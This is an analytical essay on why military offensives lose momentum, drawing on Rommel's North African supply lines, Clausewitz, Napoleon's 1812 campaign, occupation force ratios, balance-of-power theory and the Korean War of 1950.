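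The Axis forces in Libya could not live off the country, so nearly everything had to be shipped in, and petroleum took up a quarter of the cargo space. Supplies came ashore at Tripoli, Benghazi or Tobruk and went on by truck, because Libya had only two short railways. There was only one paved road, and the dust wore out engines. In October 1940 a German staff study concluded that four armoured divisions could take the Suez Canal, but that Germany could supply them only if the Italian forces left Libya. Mussolini would not accept an Italian withdrawal.

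General Erwin Rommel arrived in Libya in February 1941 with orders to stay on the defensive. He ignored them, and in April he drove the British back to the Egyptian frontier in two weeks. But he failed to take Tobruk, and his supply line now ran 1,100 miles back to Tripoli. He spent seven months trying to build up enough supplies to capture the port. When the British attacked in November, Tripoli had supplies but not enough trucks to bring them forward, and British aircraft and armoured cars forced the remaining trucks to move only at night. Rommel had to retreat most of the way back across Libya.

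The retreat restored Rommel's strength. He received two new tank battalions, found 13,000 tons of fuel at Tripoli and could get all of it to the front quickly. The British now had the long supply line, and they were 250 tons a day short of what they needed. Rommel attacked on 21 January 1942, retook Benghazi and halted in front of the British defences at Gazala for three months to rebuild his stocks. Gazala was only 280 miles from Benghazi. The round trip was about a quarter as long as the one from Tripoli to the frontier, so each truck could deliver roughly four times as much in the same time.

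On 27 May Rommel attacked again, with 560 tanks against 994. By 22 June he had won the battle and taken Tobruk, along with 33,000 prisoners, 2,000 working vehicles and 2,000 tons of fuel. The vehicles were probably worth more to him than the fuel, which was less than the 3,600 tons the Axis had bought in Tunis the previous winter.

Rommel then pushed on into Egypt, as far as El Alamein. Vego dates the culmination of this advance to late June, after almost five weeks of continuous fighting. He puts Rommel's supply line at some 1,600 miles and the British one at roughly 100. The first figure is too high, since the road from Tripoli to Alexandria was only 1,450 miles long. If the British line was 100 miles long, the Axis line was about 1,350 miles from Tripoli and 750 from Benghazi, and even Tobruk was at least 250 miles behind the front. Vego also measures the British line from Egypt, although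 British supplies had come a very long way by sea to get there. That supports Wohlstetter's point that the land journey beyond the port is what matters.

The correction makes little difference. Trucks from Benghazi could deliver only about 37% as much to El Alamein as they had to Gazala, before allowing for loading time and breakdowns. They also burned some of the fuel they carried. GrogHeads' *Afrika Korps logistics*, a post on a wargaming site, gives a rate of one ton of fuel for every 100 tons of cargo moved 100 miles. It cites no source, so the figures that follow are rough. At that rate, moving 100 tons from Tripoli to El Alamein would burn 13.5 tons of fuel. If a quarter of the cargo was petroleum, the trucks would burn more than half of that petroleum on the way. From Benghazi they would burn 30% of it.

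Vego also writes that Rommel was down to 26 operational tanks when he gave the order to dig in, late on 3 July. That is less than 5% of what he had at Gazala, and Vego does not say whether it includes Italian tanks. The number is still believable, because Rommel had dropped to about 25 tanks before, when he lost 94% of his 412 in the fighting of late 1941. "Operational" also excludes tanks waiting for repair, so he had not necessarily lost all the others for good.

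Historians disagree about whether Rommel's main supply problem was on land or at sea. According to Book and Sword's summary of *Supplying War*, van Creveld blamed the shortage of ports, railways, trucks and spare tyres more than attacks on Axis convoys by British aircraft from Malta. Rommel complained about the Italians, but van Creveld considered him generously supplied with trucks and fuel. Schreiber, in *Rommel's Desert War*, puts more weight on the sea and criticises the Axis decision not to seize Malta. Van Creveld himself seems to have given the island more weight in a 1974 article. In its note on that article, *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* gives Malta a key role and calls the fuel shortage the most serious problem.

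Tillson's figures support van Creveld's account of the summer of 1942. From January to June, the British sank only 6.2% of the cargo that the Axis sent to Africa, so Rommel's advance lost momentum while nearly all his supplies were reaching Africa. But averages can hide the loss of a few vital tankers. Manning criticises van Creveld for attributing such sinkings in 1942 to luck, when the British were reading secret Axis signals.

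The case for Malta is much stronger for late 1941. Losses at sea averaged 26.8% in the second half of that year and reached 77% in November. British air power also kept the Axis from landing supplies at Benghazi, so whatever survived the crossing had to come through Tripoli, 600 miles further west, and travel farther by road to reach Rommel.

Supply was one of several things that stopped Rommel at El Alamein. His troops were exhausted, he was very short of infantry, and he had lost his best sources of intelligence, while the British were close to their base and resisting more strongly. With more trucks he could have brought up more fuel and ammunition, but his troops would still have been exhausted.

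## Holding conquered ground and losing freedom of action

An invader has to guard the road behind it with men from the same army that fights its battles. Clausewitz thought besieging or watching fortresses could by itself soon outweigh everything the attacker had gained.

### What an invader has to guard

Clausewitz estimated that a fortress near the line of communication forces the attacker to leave behind at least twice as many men as its garrison contains. A formal siege, or an attempt to starve out one large fortress, takes a small army. The attacker can give up more than twice as many field soldiers as the defender, because half of a garrison often consisted of people who had taken no part in the war before. If half of a 5,000-man garrison is new to the war, the defender has given up 2,500 field soldiers and the attacker 10,000. Clausewitz knew that attackers in his day often left only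 a small force to watch a fortress. This ties up fewer men but may not stop the garrison from raiding the line of communication.

Clausewitz held that an attacker possesses only the country its troops actually occupy, with small corps in the field, garrisons in the large towns and posts along the roads. These detachments weaken the field army considerably, but he called them the smallest part of the problem. He worried more about the strategic flanks, the country on either side of the line of communication. In hostile country, even a small raid on a long, thinly guarded road is likely to achieve something, and it can come from any direction. The raiders are in their own country, so they only have to escape and don't need to return to their army.

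He did not think such roads were easy to cut. One raid might capture a convoy, but it would not force an army to retreat. That usually requires a long road through an enemy province, and raids that continue until small losses add up. A deep advance makes these conditions more likely.

An invader also finds it hard to change roads. An army in its own country can switch routes because it has officials and friendly people everywhere, but an army abroad has to install its own commandants, police and post stations. Clausewitz thought that the inhabitants would tolerate these along a road where they had seen the army pass. On a road where the army had never appeared, the officials would need unusually strong garrisons, and the people might drive them out.

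### How the road uses up the army

Suppose that an army of 100,000 needs 80 men to guard each kilometre of its route. If *d* is the length of the route in kilometres, then:

free troops = 100,000 − 80*d*

The army has 60,000 men free at 500 km, 28,000 at 900 km and none at 1,250 km, where all of them are guarding the road. It has lost no men in this example, so its commander could still accurately report a strength of 100,000.

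Clausewitz thought that the danger to the flanks grows faster than their length, because a long, insecure road encourages the enemy to attack it. Suppose the guard has to become denser as the road gets longer, so that a road of *d* km needs 80*d* + 0.04*d*² guards. An army of 100,000 then has 50,000 men free at 500 km and none at about 870 km.

The shape of the conquest also matters. Eighty men per kilometre of route equals 40 per kilometre of flank, since a route has two flanks. The next table compares a corridor 50 km wide with a circular territory of the same area, both guarded at 40 men per kilometre of edge. The corridor's figures exclude its two short ends.

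| Area held | Guards for a corridor | Guards for a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 km² | 40,000 (500 km long) | about 22,400 (radius 89 km) |
| 45,000 km² | 72,000 (900 km long) | about 30,100 (radius 120 km) |

Guarding the extra 20,000 km² requires 32,000 guards in the corridor and fewer than 8,000 in the circle. A circle's border grows in proportion to its radius, while its area grows with the square of the radius, so it needs fewer border guards per square kilometre as it expands. In a corridor of fixed width, the number of guards per square kilometre never falls.

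The circle loses much of this advantage if the people inside it are hostile, because it then needs garrisons throughout as well as along its edge. Its reserves also have further to travel to reach a threatened point. But an invading army can rarely choose to occupy a circular area, because it follows the roads towards the enemy's army or capital. Clausewitz described the ground it ends up defending as the tip of a triangle thrust far into the country.

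### More territory and fewer choices

Some of the troops who are not guarding the road have to face the enemy's main army, so they are not available for new operations either. Suppose that this takes 40,000 men. Suppose also that each objective off to the side, such as a depot or a provincial capital, would take 15,000 men to capture, and that a branch road also needs 80 guards per kilometre.

| Length of main route | Not guarding the road | Left after facing the enemy | Furthest side objective |
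|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 92,000 | 52,000 | about 460 km away |
| 300 km | 76,000 | 36,000 | about 260 km away |
| 500 km | 60,000 | 20,000 | about 60 km away |
| 750 km | 40,000 | none | none |

As the army advances from 100 to 500 km, it holds five times as much road, while the range within which it can do anything else falls by almost 90%. At 750 km it can only stay where it is or give something up. The general can recall the guards, but he then loses the road, the supplies it carries and his way home.

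The enemy can also influence how the general uses his remaining troops. Clausewitz observed that if 1,000 men raid a province, another 1,000 cannot stop them, because the raiders choose where to go and the defenders have to cover the whole province. He thought this advantage faded as the numbers grew, since 50,000 men can defend a moderately sized province against an equal or somewhat larger force. Small threats therefore tie down the most troops for their size, and an invader with a long road to guard is exposed to many of them.

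### Gains that release troops

Some conquests reduce an army's guard duties. If 10,000 men are watching a fortress and it surrenders, a garrison of 2,000 may be enough to hold it, and the other 8,000 can rejoin the army. Clausewitz recommended taking fortresses along the road to the rear, because they are among the few things that can protect a long line of communication.

Capturing a port can free troops that guard the supply road. If an army 500 km from its base captures a port 100 km behind its front and can bring in everything it needs by sea, it no longer has to guard the 400 km of road between the port and its base. At 80 men per kilometre, that frees 32,000 men, less the port's garrison. Holding a mountain pass can also free troops if a few thousand men there can close a stretch of flank that would otherwise need a long chain of posts. A port or a pass may also open a second route,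 so that the army no longer depends on a single road.

These cases are exceptions to the rule that every gain takes troops to hold, but they depend on geography. The port must be large enough, the sea safe enough, and the pass the only way through. The benefit also comes only once. If the army then marches another 400 km inland from its new port, it needs all 32,000 guards again.

### Napoleon in Russia, 1812

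Napoleon began crossing the river Niemen into Russia on 24 June 1812. Clausewitz tracked the central army, the part of the invasion force that marched on Moscow, using figures from the French historian Chambray. Most of the troop numbers below come from those figures.

| Place | Date in 1812 | Central army |
|---|---|---|
| Niemen | 24 June | 301,000 |
| Vitebsk | late July | 250,000 |
| Smolensk | 15 August | 182,000 |
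| Borodino | 7 September | about 130,000 |
| Moscow | mid-September | 90,000 to 100,000 |
| Berezina | late November | 31,000 to 50,000, including corps that had never reached Moscow |

Napoleon committed a large share of the invasion force to his flanks before it had fought a major battle. Marshal Macdonald's corps went north towards Riga, Marshal Oudinot's and General Saint-Cyr's corps fought around Polotsk, and an Austrian and a Saxon corps covered the south. These five corps had about 146,000 men on that summer's muster rolls, almost half as many as the central army. Napoleon also needed troops to hold the towns. By 11 August he had sixteen generals governing districts behind the army, from Berlin to Vitebsk.

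The central army shrank mainly for other reasons. By Smolensk it had sent off 13,500 men and should have had 287,500 left, but it had only 182,000. Clausewitz put its losses in action by then at no more than 10,000. The other 95,000 were sick men and stragglers, lost over 52 days and some 520 km. He pointed out that this was in summer, mostly on sandy roads and with two long halts. He attributed these losses to the large number of troops using a single road, the shortage of food, and an enemy who was retreating but not running away.

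Nobody can reliably divide those 95,000 between disease, exhaustion and desertion, because the army counted the men who were present and had little way of knowing what had happened to the rest. Many had only fallen behind, and one tally of the whole campaign includes 37,100 absentees who later rejoined. According to Significance's *Napoleon's Russian campaign 200 years on* (2012), more than half of the army were conscripts or mercenaries from twenty nationalities, which makes heavy desertion likely but does not show how many men deserted.

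The evidence about which diseases the soldiers had is better, but it comes from the end of the campaign. *Paratyphoid Fever and Relapsing Fever in 1812 Napoleon's Devastated Army* (Barbieri, 2025) reports on DNA sequenced from the teeth of 13 soldiers buried at Vilnius in December 1812. Four had the bacterium that causes paratyphoid fever and two had the one that causes relapsing fever, which lice spread; one soldier had both. The study found no typhus, long suspected as the main disease, though an earlier study had reported it in other soldiers from the same site. Barbieri does not rule typhus out, because old DNA decays and the method can miss small amounts. These 13 men died in December, so their remains also cannot show what killed soldiers in July.

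Battle caused a larger share of the losses after Smolensk. At Borodino, 125,000 to 130,000 French and allied troops fought 110,000 to 130,000 Russians, according to Napoleon-Empire's *Battle of Borodino*, and probably lost around 30,000. Clausewitz put the central army's total losses at 144,000 by Borodino and 198,000 eight days later in Moscow. The 144,000 probably excludes the casualties of the battle. Graham's translation includes them, but the army would then have lost another 54,000 men in about a week of marching, which is hard to believe. Even allowing 10,000 for the fighting around Smolensk, combat accounts for only about a quarter of the 198,000.

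Napoleon's central army had lost about two-thirds of its men by mid-September, before any frost. He had begun with more than twice as many men as the Russians facing him. At Borodino the two sides were about equal, and near Moscow the Russians became clearly superior.

#### The figures on Minard's map

Many people know these losses from a map drawn in 1869 by the French engineer Charles-Joseph Minard. It shows the army as a band that gets thinner as the men disappear. The statistician Edward Tufte suggested that it may be the best statistical graphic ever drawn, a claim that *Death from Above in Minard’s Napoleon Map* (2021) calls "somewhat hyperbolic". Minard started with 422,000 men, but modern estimates are in the 450,000s or even the 480,000s, according to masswerk's *Observing Minard Observing Napoléon*. Minard stated in his caption that he drew the troops under Prince Jérôme and Marshal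 Davout as if they had always marched with the main army, although they went by way of Minsk and Mogilev and rejoined it later. The band is therefore too thick for the first few weeks.

Chez Voila's *13 facts you didn't know about the Minard map* uses Minard's figures to argue that Napoleon had lost 322,000 of his 422,000 men, or about 75%, by the time he reached Moscow, mainly to starvation. But the 322,000 includes the corps that turned off towards Riga and Polotsk, which Minard drew as separate branches and which had about 95,000 men on the muster rolls. Without them, 327,000 men stayed on the Moscow road and about 227,000 of them disappeared, or 69%, which is close to Clausewitz's two-thirds. Counting detached corps as losses may also explain why Significance says the army shrank by half in six weeks, when Clausewitz's central army lost about 40% of its strength in more than seven.

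The argument about starvation is weaker. Hungry men fall ill, fall behind and desert, so hunger probably contributed to most of the losses, but neither Minard's figures nor Clausewitz's separate it from the other causes.

#### From Smolensk to the Berezina

Napoleon had few choices left at Smolensk, as Clausewitz showed by considering what would have happened if the Russian army had turned south towards Kaluga instead of falling back on Moscow. If Napoleon had sent 40,000 of his roughly 160,000 men to take Moscow, he would have had 120,000 to follow the Russian army, and Clausewitz thought that no more than 90,000 of them would have been left by the time of a battle. The Russians would have outnumbered him by 30,000 and probably won. Napoleon held a corridor more than 500 km long, but he could not go after the city and the army separately, and could pursue both only because the Russians stayed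 on the Moscow road.

Napoleon took Moscow without destroying the Russian army, and Clausewitz judged the city worthless to him without that victory. By then Napoleon no longer had the strength to try again. Clausewitz wrote that the French army was not fit to march even one day beyond Moscow. The Russians therefore had nothing further east to protect and could safely send troops against the French flanks and the road home. Their main army took up a position to the south-west, near Kaluga, threatening that road. Clausewitz noted that a similar flanking position would have ruined the Russians at the start of the campaign, when the French were three times as strong.

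Napoleon left Moscow on 19 October. He won a battle at Maloyaroslavets, on the way to Kaluga, but the victory did not change the balance of forces, and he retreated along the road his army had already stripped of food.

The loss of Minsk shows the danger of leaving a weak garrison. The town held two million rations and 4,700 sick and wounded men, but it had no fortifications and only a few small battalions to defend it, several of them newly raised and unreliable. The Austrian corps that should have covered it was far to the south-west, chasing another Russian force. A Russian army under Admiral Chichagov came from the south, destroyed most of the garrison in the field and took the town on 16 November. Five days later it captured the bridge over the Berezina at Borisov, on Napoleon's line of retreat, while a second Russian army approached from the north.

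When Napoleon heard that Minsk had fallen, he had only about 25,000 soldiers with him, along with some 40,000 stragglers and civilians. Oudinot's corps and Marshal Victor's reserve then joined him. Chambray thought Napoleon had barely 31,000 fighting men at the Berezina, while an officer who was there believed he had 50,000. If the true figure was about 47,000, more than half of them had never been to Moscow. The Russians had about 75,000 in the area. Napoleon had burned his pontoon train a few days earlier to save horses, so his engineers stood up to their shoulders in freezing water and built two bridges from whatever timber they could find. Most of the organised troops got across, largely because poor information had sent Chichagov the wrong way, but within days hardly 13,000 men were still with their units.

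The worst cold came after that, between 5 and 7 December, when the temperature fell from about −25 °C to −32 °C. The cold killed a great many men, and frost and snow had already done serious harm in November. But the central army had lost about twice as many men on the way to Moscow as it had left when the retreat began. Marching also wore down the Russians. By Clausewitz's figures, their main army left Kaluga with 120,000 men and reached Vilna with 30,000, and few of the missing had fallen in combat. The Russians could withstand these losses because they were moving through their own country against an enemy who was losing men even faster.

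### How many troops it takes to hold a population

Napoleon was mostly trying to hold a road. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) argues that the force used to hold a whole country should be in proportion to its population, not to the number of rebels, because soldiers and police have to protect or control the inhabitants wherever they are. It compares past operations by the number of security personnel per thousand inhabitants.

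| Case | Security forces per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after October 1945 | 2.2 |
| Cambodia, United Nations mission | 2.2 |
| Punjab, campaign against Sikh militants | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 |

At 20 soldiers per thousand inhabitants, an army of 100,000 can hold five million people, with no troops left to fight. At 2.2 per thousand, it can hold 45 million. An army can therefore hold nine times as many people if they don't resist. The lower figure comes from Germany after it had surrendered completely, an advantage that an invader in the middle of a war doesn't have. Thinly populated country needs fewer garrisons, but it also has less food for an army to take.

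The figure of 20 per thousand became well known during the American war in Iraq, but the evidence behind it is thin. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that not all of them ended in success. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, counted only 13 of them in *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016). McGrath's *Troop Density* compared seven operations and found that the standard rested on questionable assumptions.

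The result also depends on whom one counts. Malaya had about 5.5 million people, so the nearly 40,000 regular soldiers come to about 7 per thousand residents. Another 71,000 police and special constables bring the ratio to 20, the figure Quinlivan used. Adding the Home Guard of 210,000, many of whom were unarmed or inactive, raises it to 58. Most of the people holding Malaya were not soldiers from abroad, and an invader that cannot recruit local police would have to supply the whole force from its own army.

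The American counterinsurgency manual of 2006, quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), preferred troop density to any fixed ratio of soldiers to insurgents. The manuals of 2013 and 2014 dropped both measures, as Small Wars Journal reports. Yet the Dupuy Institute's study of 83 cases found that outcomes closely followed the ratio of troops to insurgents. Governments with more than ten soldiers per insurgent nearly always won, although some won with far fewer. The sample is much larger than Quinlivan's, but a winning government usually faces fewer insurgents, so a high ratio may partly result from success. Several other studies, using different methods, also found some link between manpower and results. It is reasonable to conclude that holding a resisting population takes a lot of people, but not that 20 per thousand inhabitants is enough or always necessary.

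A long occupation also ties up more troops than are in the country at any one time, because units have to come home to rest and retrain. If each tour lasts *T* months and a share *f* of the army is away, then:

months at home between tours = *T*(1 − *f*)/*f*

If soldiers serve six-month tours, they get 24 months at home between tours when a fifth of the army is away, but 12 when a third is away. Quinlivan calculated that keeping ten troops per thousand residents in a city of one million could require about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. Within two years, every infantry soldier would have served there, and many would have started a second tour.

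## How opponents and third parties respond

An advance wears the attacker down through long supply lines and guard duty, and it also changes what other people decide to do. The defender may fight harder or give up, allies may desert either side, and the victor's own government may relax. The commander has to guess at these decisions, which are harder to estimate than distances, and any of them can help or hurt him.

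### Collapse or greater effort

To judge whether a defeat would stun the enemy or rouse him, Clausewitz told commanders to look at the character of the people and the government, the nature of the country and its alliances. He did not say how to weigh these against each other.

He was more definite about landings from the sea. He thought a British landing in France would always increase the total resistance France could offer, because it would draw in people who would otherwise have stayed out. A large landing made sense only if a province opposed to its government would help the invaders. Threatening the coast was more worthwhile, since the French had to keep a considerable force there to watch it.

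The winning side, he added, often relaxes just when following up the victory requires new efforts.

### Which allies leave

Clausewitz thought the size of the defeated state mattered a great deal. When a great state with smaller allies loses, the allies usually leave it soon, and the victor grows stronger with every blow. When a small state faces destruction, other states come to its defence much sooner. Even states that helped defeat it may change sides to prevent its complete ruin.

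He gave no reasons for this rule, but some are easy to suggest. Small states often join a great one for protection or out of fear, and its heavy defeat weakens both motives. When a small state is about to disappear, its neighbours can expect to have the victor on their own borders.

When an attacker's ally changes sides, the difference in strength shifts by twice the size of the allied contingent. If an attacker has 150,000 men against 120,000, and an allied contingent of 20,000 goes over to the defender, the attacker becomes outnumbered 140,000 to 130,000 without a battle. This happened to Napoleon on a large scale. Prussia and Austria both lent him troops for the invasion of Russia, and both were at war with him by August 1813.

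### Balance-of-power theory

Balance-of-power theory makes a similar claim about whole systems of states. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests a version of the theory in which no state comes to dominate a system of several states, because the other leading states see the danger and act against it. They can form alliances or build up their own forces, including by copying the strongest state's weapons and institutions. Political scientists call both responses balancing. States that instead join the stronger side, for safety or a share of the gains, are said to be bandwagoning.

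The theory also predicts who will resist. Neighbours of a rising state have the most to lose, and they can fight on the defensive without moving their forces far. Strong states have more reason to resist than weak ones because their contribution can change the result. The weakest and most exposed states can do little, so they hide or join the rising power.

Expansion can also bring in opponents who were not previously involved. As an empire grows, it puts pressure on peoples beyond its old borders, and some respond by forming their own states. In modern Europe, Russia and the United States came from the edges of the system to oppose states rising at its centre.

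### Why balancing fails

Stopping a dangerous state benefits every state it threatens, including those that did nothing to help. Suppose four states face a rising power, and each will lose 12 if that power dominates them. A state that joins a coalition against it gives up 5 and raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. Joining therefore reduces the state's own expected loss from domination by only 3, so it does better by staying out. But joining would also reduce the expected loss of each of the other three states by 3, for a total reduction of 12 across the group.

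If all four reason this way, each loses 12, whereas each would have given up only 5 and been safe if all had joined. Economists call this free riding. A state on the frontier that stood to lose 30 would join, because its help would reduce its own expected loss by 7.5. Distant states may count on this.

Governments may also recognise the threat too late, or disagree about which state poses it. Kaufman and colleagues point out that where several states are ambitious, action against one can help another. A state may reasonably side with a strong but distant power against a weaker one next door, then find that it has helped the stronger power remove its most dangerous rival. Building up forces at home is also difficult, because reforms that strengthen the state usually hurt powerful people inside it.

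A rising state can exploit all of this by offering one neighbour a share of another's land, bribing officials, or making peace with some opponents while it deals with the rest. Suppose it has a strength of 40 and each of its four neighbours has 20. Together they have twice its strength, but it outmatches any one of them two to one. The next table compares its strength with that of the surviving neighbours if it conquers them one at a time while the others stay out of the fighting.

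| States conquered | Each conquest adds 10 to its strength | Each conquest ties down 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 against 80 | 40 against 80 |
| One | 50 against 60 | 30 against 60 |
| Two | 60 against 40 | 20 against 40 |

If conquest adds to the attacker's strength, the neighbours have very little time to respond. After the first conquest, the three survivors together are still nominally stronger than the attacker, but if divided command reduces their strength by a fifth, they have 48 against the attacker's 50. If conquest ties down troops instead, the survivors can wait. Together they keep their two-to-one advantage, and after two conquests each of them is as strong as the attacker.

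Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* gives rough figures for when balancing can work. A state that gains power becomes safer until it has about a third of the military capabilities in the system. Further growth then makes it less safe, because allies leave and neutral states join its enemies. Beyond about 45% it becomes safer again, because no coalition can expect to beat it. In the example above, the rising state starts with exactly a third (40 out of 120), and a single profitable conquest takes it just past 45% (50 out of 110).

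Both figures are weakly supported. The first comes from research on land powers in Europe, and Fiammenghi concedes that it may look arbitrary. The second rests on the argument that coalitions always waste some of their strength, and on another scholar's description of a system that one state nearly dominates. Fiammenghi is more convincing in arguing that the strength of those who resist matters, rather than their number. Many states sided with Napoleon, but Austria, Britain and Russia were enough to put France in danger.

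### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. By August its army had pushed South Korean and American forces, fighting under United Nations command, into a corner of the peninsula around the port of Pusan. On 15 September General Douglas MacArthur landed X Corps at Inchon, near Seoul and 150 miles behind the besieging army. Vego describes the landing as a way to cut the North Koreans' supply lines and so make their offensive culminate faster than attrition could. The Eighth Army attacked out of the Pusan perimeter at the same time, and the North Korean army quickly collapsed.

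#### The decision to go north

The United Nations had gone to war to repel an invasion, and by the end of September it had largely succeeded. It then adopted a larger aim. On 27 September the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur to destroy the North Korean armed forces. They allowed him to cross the 38th parallel, the old dividing line, as long as neither China nor the Soviet Union had sent in major forces or announced that it would. Only Korean troops were to operate near the Chinese border.

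South Korean units crossed the 38th parallel around 1 October 1950. On 7 October the UN General Assembly endorsed the goal of a unified, independent and democratic Korea, and American divisions followed over the next few days. By then the aim of the war had expanded from restoring the border to abolishing the North Korean state.

China had already objected. On 30 September Premier Zhou Enlai said publicly that the Chinese people would not stand by while imperialists invaded a neighbour. Early on 3 October he summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel, but not if only South Korean troops did.

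The message reached Washington within hours, and most officials took it for a bluff. They distrusted Panikkar, whom they considered too friendly to Beijing. They also reasoned that China had missed its best chance in the summer, when a modest force might have driven the Americans off the peninsula. On 15 October MacArthur told President Truman that China was very unlikely to intervene. He thought only 50,000 or 60,000 Chinese troops could cross the Yalu, the river on the border.

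#### The Chinese attack

Mao Zedong had ordered the intervention a week earlier. The main Chinese force began crossing the Yalu on 19 October, the day UN troops entered Pyongyang, and marched at night to avoid American aircraft. Meanwhile the victors were relaxing, much as Clausewitz would have expected. The Eighth Army asked to send ammunition ships on to Japan, and planners in Washington prepared to move a division to Europe. On 24 October MacArthur lifted the restriction on American troops near the border.

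The Chinese attacked the next day. In less than two weeks they broke several South Korean regiments and badly damaged an American one at Unsan, then withdrew into the hills. MacArthur's intelligence staff still believed that fewer than 100,000 Chinese were in Korea. By late November there were about 300,000, with eighteen divisions in the west and twelve in the east. The Chinese faced the Eighth Army, which had eight American and South Korean divisions and several allied brigades, and X Corps, which had five divisions. They had far less artillery than their opponents and almost no air support.

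Britain proposed a demilitarised zone south of the border, which would have left the UN forces roughly on the narrow waist of the peninsula. MacArthur opposed this, and on 24 November the Eighth Army set off for the Yalu in an offensive he hoped would end the war.

The Chinese attacked on the night of 25 November, broke the South Korean corps on the Eighth Army's right, and threatened to get behind the rest of the army. The Eighth Army abandoned Pyongyang on 5 December and was back near the 38th parallel by the middle of the month, after a retreat of about 120 miles. In the east, the Chinese surrounded some 30,000 UN troops around the Chosin reservoir in extreme cold. Most of these troops fought their way to the coast, and by Christmas Eve ships had evacuated about 105,000 soldiers from the port of Hungnam.

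The Chinese then went too far themselves. They took Seoul in early January 1951 and pushed on towards the 37th parallel, but they were exhausted and short of food and ammunition. The UN forces counterattacked and retook Seoul in March. When the war ended in 1953, the front was close to the old dividing line. The UN had lost nearly all it had won in the north but had kept the south.

North Korea fits Clausewitz's rule that a small state on the point of destruction finds protectors. But the crossing of the parallel may not have been the only reason China entered the war. China began gathering an army near the border in July, two months before Inchon, and Stalin pressed Mao to send troops. Nobody can know whether China would have fought a UN army that stopped at the parallel or at the peninsula's waist. Zhou's distinction between American and South Korean troops suggests that who advanced mattered,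 as well as how far.

#### Supply and dispersion

Supply problems slowed the UN advance. The fighting had wrecked bridges and railways, and MacArthur's decision to send X Corps round to the east coast by sea tied up the port of Inchon when the Eighth Army needed it. The Eighth Army had to delay its final offensive until late November, largely to wait for supplies.

Korea's shape also spread the troops out. The peninsula is about 100 miles wide at its waist and several times wider along its northern border. Thirteen divisions would each cover about 8 miles of a 100-mile front, but about 31 miles of a 400-mile front. Mountains left a gap of at least 20 miles between the Eighth Army and X Corps, whose commanders reported separately to MacArthur in Tokyo. Vego lists the width and depth of a theatre among the causes of culmination because they disperse the attacker's strength.

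The fighting at Chosin suggests how much preparation mattered. The commander of the 1st Marine Division distrusted his orders. He advanced slowly, stocked supplies along his only road and began an airstrip near the reservoir, and his division came out still able to fight. On the reservoir's other shore, an army task force of about 3,000 men had arrived hastily and piecemeal. The Chinese destroyed it, and fewer than 400 of the men who reached the marines were still fit to fight. The two forces had different missions and training, so the comparison is rough.

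Supply shortages and dispersion therefore explain much of the defeat's severity, but not why the advance turned into a retreat. Before the Chinese intervened, the scattered UN columns faced the remains of a beaten army. Shortages could have delayed the columns for weeks, but the North Koreans could not have driven them back 120 miles.

### The theory outside modern Europe

One war is not enough to test a theory about systems of states, and most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory came from modern Europe. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked for evidence outside modern Europe. The same nine scholars wrote the eight case studies, including two on Rome, in the book edited by Kaufman and colleagues.

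| System | Period | Broad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Assyria and the Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated the region, then fell to its enemies |
| Greek cities and Persia | Fifth century BCE | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Rome and the Mediterranean | From about 200 BCE | Rome dominated for centuries |
| India | About 600–232 BCE | The Mauryan empire took most of the subcontinent |
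| China | To 221 BCE | The state of Qin conquered all its rivals |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, which Spain then conquered |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China stood at the top of a lasting hierarchy |

Kaufman and colleagues counted a system as balanced if it had two or more leading powers, and as hegemonic if one state effectively controlled the foreign policy of most of the others. They also looked at how states behaved, because states might try to balance and still lose. They counted an alliance as balancing only if it aimed to check the state that might dominate the whole system. A state that joined the potential hegemon to settle a quarrel with a neighbour was bandwagoning.

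In the case studies, one state repeatedly came to dominate the rest. Other states did resist, but often too weakly or too late. In China, Qin conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BCE, and Qi, the last to fall, had stayed out while Qin defeated the others. Kaufman and colleagues credit administration for much of this kind of success. A state that governs its conquests well can turn them into further power, as in the middle column of the table of invented figures above. Geography had no consistent effect. Mountains may have kept the Greeks apart, but they did not stop the Medes from uniting in Iran.

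One objection is that Assyria, Rome and Qin are famous because they succeeded, so a study built around them will find a lot of domination. Kaufman and colleagues tried to address this by also comparing the theory with a larger dataset covering most of the known history of relations between states.

Defenders of the theory have other replies. Kenneth Waltz, its best-known modern advocate, held that hegemony always leads to balance eventually. Assyria did fall, but Rome's dominance lasted for centuries, and a prediction without a time limit is almost impossible to refute. Stephen Walt argues that states balance against threats, and the most threatening state need not be the strongest. The study deliberately excluded this version, so its results do not count against him. *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (Walt 2026) applies the theory to other countries' reactions to threats from President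 Trump. Korea also fits Walt's version well, since China responded to an army approaching its border.

Other scholars limit the theory's scope. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that the great powers consistently acted against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers or against sea powers that were comparably dominant in the wider world. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, report that more and larger alliances have formed with the leading sea power than against it. They attribute this to sea powers caring more about markets than about taking land from other great powers.

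The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory and concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) that the evidence ruled out its stronger versions but might support a weak one. This seems right. States often try to balance but may not succeed, and a general who counts on his neighbours' disunity will sometimes be correct.

### When resistance is enough

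Resistance stops an expanding state when enough strength reaches the right place before the state has absorbed its gains. This is most likely when the state expands by land close to a strong neighbour. China in 1950 had an army near the Yalu and could decide to use it within weeks. Qin's six rivals were together stronger than Qin for much of their history, but they had to agree among themselves, and Qin could buy some of them off. One determined neighbour can be more dangerous to an attacker than a larger coalition.

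How quickly conquests yield resources also matters. Where they yield a lot, resistance that would have stopped the attacker one year may only slow it the next.

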